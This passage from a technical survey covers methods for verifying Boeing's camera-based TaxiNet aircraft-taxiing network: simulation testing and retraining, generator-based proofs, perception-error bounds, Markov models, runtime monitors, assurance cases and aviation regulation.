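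Zheng and colleagues recommend a more limited use of world models in vehicles and robots. A language or vision model would help build an explicit description of the surroundings, such as a map of objects and their movements, but would not control the machine directly. Engineers could then verify the planning and control software that uses the description. They warn that the description inherits errors from the sensors and the perception network, and that some uncertainty about what the sensors show will remain in open environments.

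## Combining the methods on one system: an aircraft that taxis by camera

Boeing has developed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway or runway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and an ordinary program turns the estimates into steering commands. Several research groups have applied different methods to this system or to a smaller copy of it.

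### Two networks and three requirements

The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each picture, TaxiNet estimates the distance p from the centreline, in metres, and the angle θ between the aircraft's direction and the centreline, in degrees. As *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* describes, Boeing's network has 24 layers and takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) introduced a much smaller version that verifiers could handle. It has 32 ReLUs and takes grey pictures of 8 by 16 pixels. Its controller sets the steering angle to

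φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the aircraft is 5 metres off the centreline and pointing 10 degrees further away, the command is −8.1 degrees, which turns it back. But the controller receives only the network's estimates of these values. If the estimate of θ is always 1 degree too high, the aircraft settles where −0.74p − 0.44 = 0, about 0.6 metres off the centreline. If the estimate of p is always off by 1 metre, the aircraft settles 1 metre from the centreline.

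The requirements differ too. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, while other studies only required it to stay on the pavement, with the edge at 8 or 10 metres. A proof for the small network and the 10-metre limit therefore does not show whether Boeing's network meets the 1.5-metre limit.

### Finding failures in simulation and retraining

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested Boeing's network with VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had trained the network on, so they did not know where to expect gaps. A Scenic program varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the aircraft's starting position and direction. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, so it had to get within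 1.5 metres of the line in ten seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2 per cent of the time and left the runway 9.1 per cent of the time. Plotting the margin against each condition showed that the network did badly in the dim light of early morning, at a crossing with another runway where the markings disappeared, and on clear afternoons. The clear afternoons were puzzling because the pictures were bright. The team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, and the erratic performance disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. When they gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement in all the cases that had failed, so the perception network was at fault every time.

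They then retrained the network on new simulated pictures, using the same number as before.

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more pictures of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the crossing but worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Training on extra pictures of a known weakness can also lower a network's overall score. When the team further trained the network that had scored 82 per cent on more pictures of the crossing, its score fell to 73 per cent. Training it on more pictures of random conditions instead raised its score to 85 per cent.

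Random simulation can expose common failures whatever their cause, but it usually misses rare ones and those that occur only in conditions the Scenic program leaves out, such as darkness. Many runs also started from awkward positions, so the percentages are not failure rates for ordinary taxiing. Fremont and colleagues still consider a 14 per cent failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing does not intend to deploy.

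### Replacing the camera with a picture generator

To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, a verifier needs to know which pictures the camera could take in each position. Nobody can write this down as a formula over pixels. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to produce the pictures. (Sydney Katz led this work, not the Guy Katz who introduced Reluplex.) The generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers that vary the picture's appearance, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Its output goes straight into the small taxiing network, so the two together form one network with four inputs instead of 128. The proof then has four steps:

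1. Divide the possible values of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a zonotope analysis with splitting to bound the steering commands, for every position in the cell and every picture the generator can produce there.
3. Work out which cells the aircraft could enter next.
4. Mark the cells outside the runway as unsafe, then keep marking any cell that could lead to a marked one.

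An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway. The unmarked cells include every distance from the centreline up to the 10-metre edge, as long as the aircraft points roughly straight ahead. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, and probably has no time to turn. A second calculation showed that an aircraft starting on the runway, within 10 degrees of straight ahead, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

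Unlike simulation, this proof covers every position in a cell, so it would find a rare combination of position and picture that makes the network steer off the runway. But it covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 pictures from a 200-metre stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day for future work. The proof could therefore miss failures like those caused by the shadow and the crossing. They also measured how far each training picture was from the nearest generated one. This can expose a poor generator, but a small distance does not guarantee that the network produces the same output for both pictures.

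In *GUARDIAN* (2026), the controller is provably safe from most starting positions under normal conditions, but an attacker can make the aircraft leave the runway by changing the pixels slightly, by up to 0.021. GUARDIAN is a filter on the controller's commands, designed to keep the system safe under such attacks. *SAVER* (2024) instead adds random noise to every pixel. In its test, the aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline and taxied 100 metres. The analysis found that the aircraft's probability of getting within 1 metre of the centreline was below 90 per cent.

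*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) points out that the generator approach also needed tiny pictures and a simplified generator, and proposes a method for larger networks. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead uses explicit geometry to compute the picture from the position. This removes the doubt about what a trained generator has learned, but it requires a good geometric description of the scene, which Katz and colleagues argue is often unavailable for complicated real scenes. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) keeps the generator, trained on 20,000 pictures with known positions, and gives a lower bound on the probability of safety.

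### Limiting the perception error

Engineers can avoid modelling images by working out how wrong the position estimates can be before the vehicle becomes unsafe. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents such a method. It was tested on a simulated lane-following car and a farm robot rather than an aircraft, but the car's perception system estimates the same two quantities as TaxiNet.

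The method divides the states into regions and fits a straight-line formula to the network's estimates in each region, which captures any consistent bias. An optimiser then finds the largest distance from that line within which every estimate still leads to a safe next state. If all estimates stay within this distance, the vehicle is provably safe. Sampling is used to assess how often they do.

In a simplified aircraft model, the safe distance between the estimated and true offsets depends on the state. Suppose each correction subtracts half the estimated offset z from the true offset p, so that the next offset is p − 0.5z, and the proof requires that the offset never grows. At p = 4 metres, any estimate between 0 and 16 metres meets this requirement, so an error of up to 4 metres is safe. At p = 0.2 metres, the estimate must lie between 0 and 0.8 metres, so an error of just over 0.2 metres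 can make the offset grow.

Hsieh and colleagues saw this effect in their results. In some regions, more than 90 per cent of the estimates were within the safe distance, but the share could be low when the car was in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead. The car was in little danger there, so a low share does not always mean a serious fault. The method shows engineers where the perception network is least adequate for the controller. Like any sampling method, it can miss errors that occur only in conditions that were not sampled. In an earlier version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) also warn against reading the share as the probability that the whole system is safe, because the samples may not resemble real driving.

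*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a related approach to Boeing's network. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) takes error limits from test pictures, computes whether the worst errors within those limits could push the aircraft off the runway, and uses the results to choose better controller settings. One controller reacted so strongly to its estimated position that an error in the estimate made it over-correct and leave the runway. The limits in this comparison covered 99.7 per cent of errors, so at one picture per second, an error outside them would still occur about every five and a half minutes on average.

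### A Markov model from measured errors

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* includes all the measured errors and calculates how likely they are to cause a failure. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues ran Boeing's network on 11,108 pictures and sorted its estimates into five positions and three headings. The table shows how often the network gave each answer for the heading.

| True heading | Network's answer: left | Straight | Right |
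|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages, and similar ones for position, become the probabilities in a Markov chain. A failure means moving more than 8 metres from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees. The study shows the failure probabilities only as curves, but we can calculate the most likely quick route off the taxiway from its tables. An aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead leaves the taxiway in three steps if the controller makes three mistakes:

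- It turns right, usually because the network thinks the aircraft is pointing left (probability 0.266).
- It goes straight when it should turn back (0.199).
- It goes straight again (0.172).

The product is about 0.009, so this happens in nearly 1 per cent of cases. This is not a realistic failure rate, because the model is so coarse that a single wrong turn moves the aircraft into a different position and heading class.

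The researchers also tested a runtime check, which looks for patterns in the network's internal values that had accompanied large errors on other pictures. It rejected 17.9 per cent of the pictures, and the system took a new picture after each rejection. On the accepted pictures, the three probabilities drop to 0.237, 0.149 and 0.111, and their product to 0.004. The check more than halves this risk, although it raises the share of correct headings only from 70 to 76 per cent.

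After a set number of rejections in a row, the system goes to a safe state. If rejections were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be about three in 100 million. But a shadow could cause several in a row, just as low sun caused repeated misses in the earlier car example. If the three mistakes above had a common cause, the probability of all three could be as high as 17 per cent. The model can find sequences of ordinary errors that add up to an accident, but it would underestimate the risk from a lasting problem such as the afternoon shadow. Using separate error tables for each condition, as in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, would partly correct this.

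### A monitor with a backup

A team at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment company, assumed that the network would sometimes be wrong and built a safety system around it. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents a demonstration of this system, which follows the Simplex design and uses several different monitors. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, when the team simulated a defect in the learned component, the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

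Such a system can catch failures that nobody predicted, including the shadow and the crossing, as long as they cause a deviation the monitors can measure. It misses failures that also cause errors in the monitors. One simulated defect shows the mechanism works, but not how often it would catch real errors. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines a shield with conformal prediction to allow for errors in perception. Its test replaced the aircraft with a small wheeled robot on a simulated taxiway and used pictures from that simulator for both training and calibration.

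### Putting the evidence into an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument for a safety claim. It divides the claim into steps and states the evidence and assumptions for each one. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends analysing both the whole system and the learned component, and working out how statistical guarantees for the component carry over to the system.

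The short assurance case below uses invented numbers. Its claim is that a taxiing aircraft leaves the taxiway on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips under approved conditions.

| Step | What it states | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | If every estimate is within 1 metre and 3 degrees of the truth, the aircraft stays on the taxiway | Proof by reachability analysis | The model of the aircraft's motion is accurate |
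| Perception | An estimate exceeds these limits on fewer than 1 per cent of trips | 299 random trips without such an error (95 per cent confidence) | The trips represent the approved conditions |
| Monitoring | When an estimate exceeds the limits, the monitor fails to stop the aircraft in time in fewer than 10 per cent of cases | 29 trips with such errors, all stopped in time (95 per cent confidence) | These errors represent the ones that will occur in use |

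The control step shows that the aircraft can leave the taxiway only if an estimate exceeds its limits and the monitor also fails. The probability of leaving the taxiway is therefore below 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Each statistical step has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the conclusion holds with at least 90 per cent confidence.

The multiplication doesn't require network errors and monitor failures to be independent, because the monitoring step counts only trips on which the network was wrong. But this makes the evidence hard to collect. If the network is wrong on fewer than 1 in 100 trips, finding 29 such trips takes more than 2,900 trips on average. Engineers could insert artificial faults instead, as Collins did, but they would have to argue that these are as hard to detect as real ones.

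The simulation results help define the approved conditions. For the original network, they would be a reason to exclude early mornings and runway crossings. If engineers retrain the network, the control step remains valid, but they have to collect new evidence for the other two steps. Even if the case is sound, 1 in 1,000 is a weak limit, because an airport with 500 such trips a day could have an aircraft leave the taxiway every two days.

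The published TaxiNet studies do not together form a case like this one, because they concern different networks, requirements and conditions. Boeing's network would also fail the perception step, because its average errors on the 11,108 pictures were 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees.

### What aviation regulators accept

Manufacturers usually develop aircraft software under a standard called DO-178C. Engineers derive tests from the requirements and measure code coverage, because code that no test reaches may do something unintended. Code coverage is of little use for a network (see the section on testing). Collins Aerospace's talk *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) states that nothing in a learned component's source code can be traced to requirements, and that engineers could not yet rely on code coverage or formal methods to rule out unintended behaviour. The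 talk's abstract concludes that this essentially rules out learned components in safety-critical aerospace applications. Adding a monitor and backup can get around this problem, because engineers can write both as conventional software and certify them by existing methods.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence that developers have built and checked a learned component rigorously enough. Its first guidance, published in 2021, covers "level 1" applications, which assist people. A system that steers an aircraft by itself is beyond that level. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a report on using formal methods for learning assurance. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. Bensalem and colleagues (2023) found that guidelines and standards for safety-critical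 systems in general offered only high-level principles and left the choice of concrete methods open.
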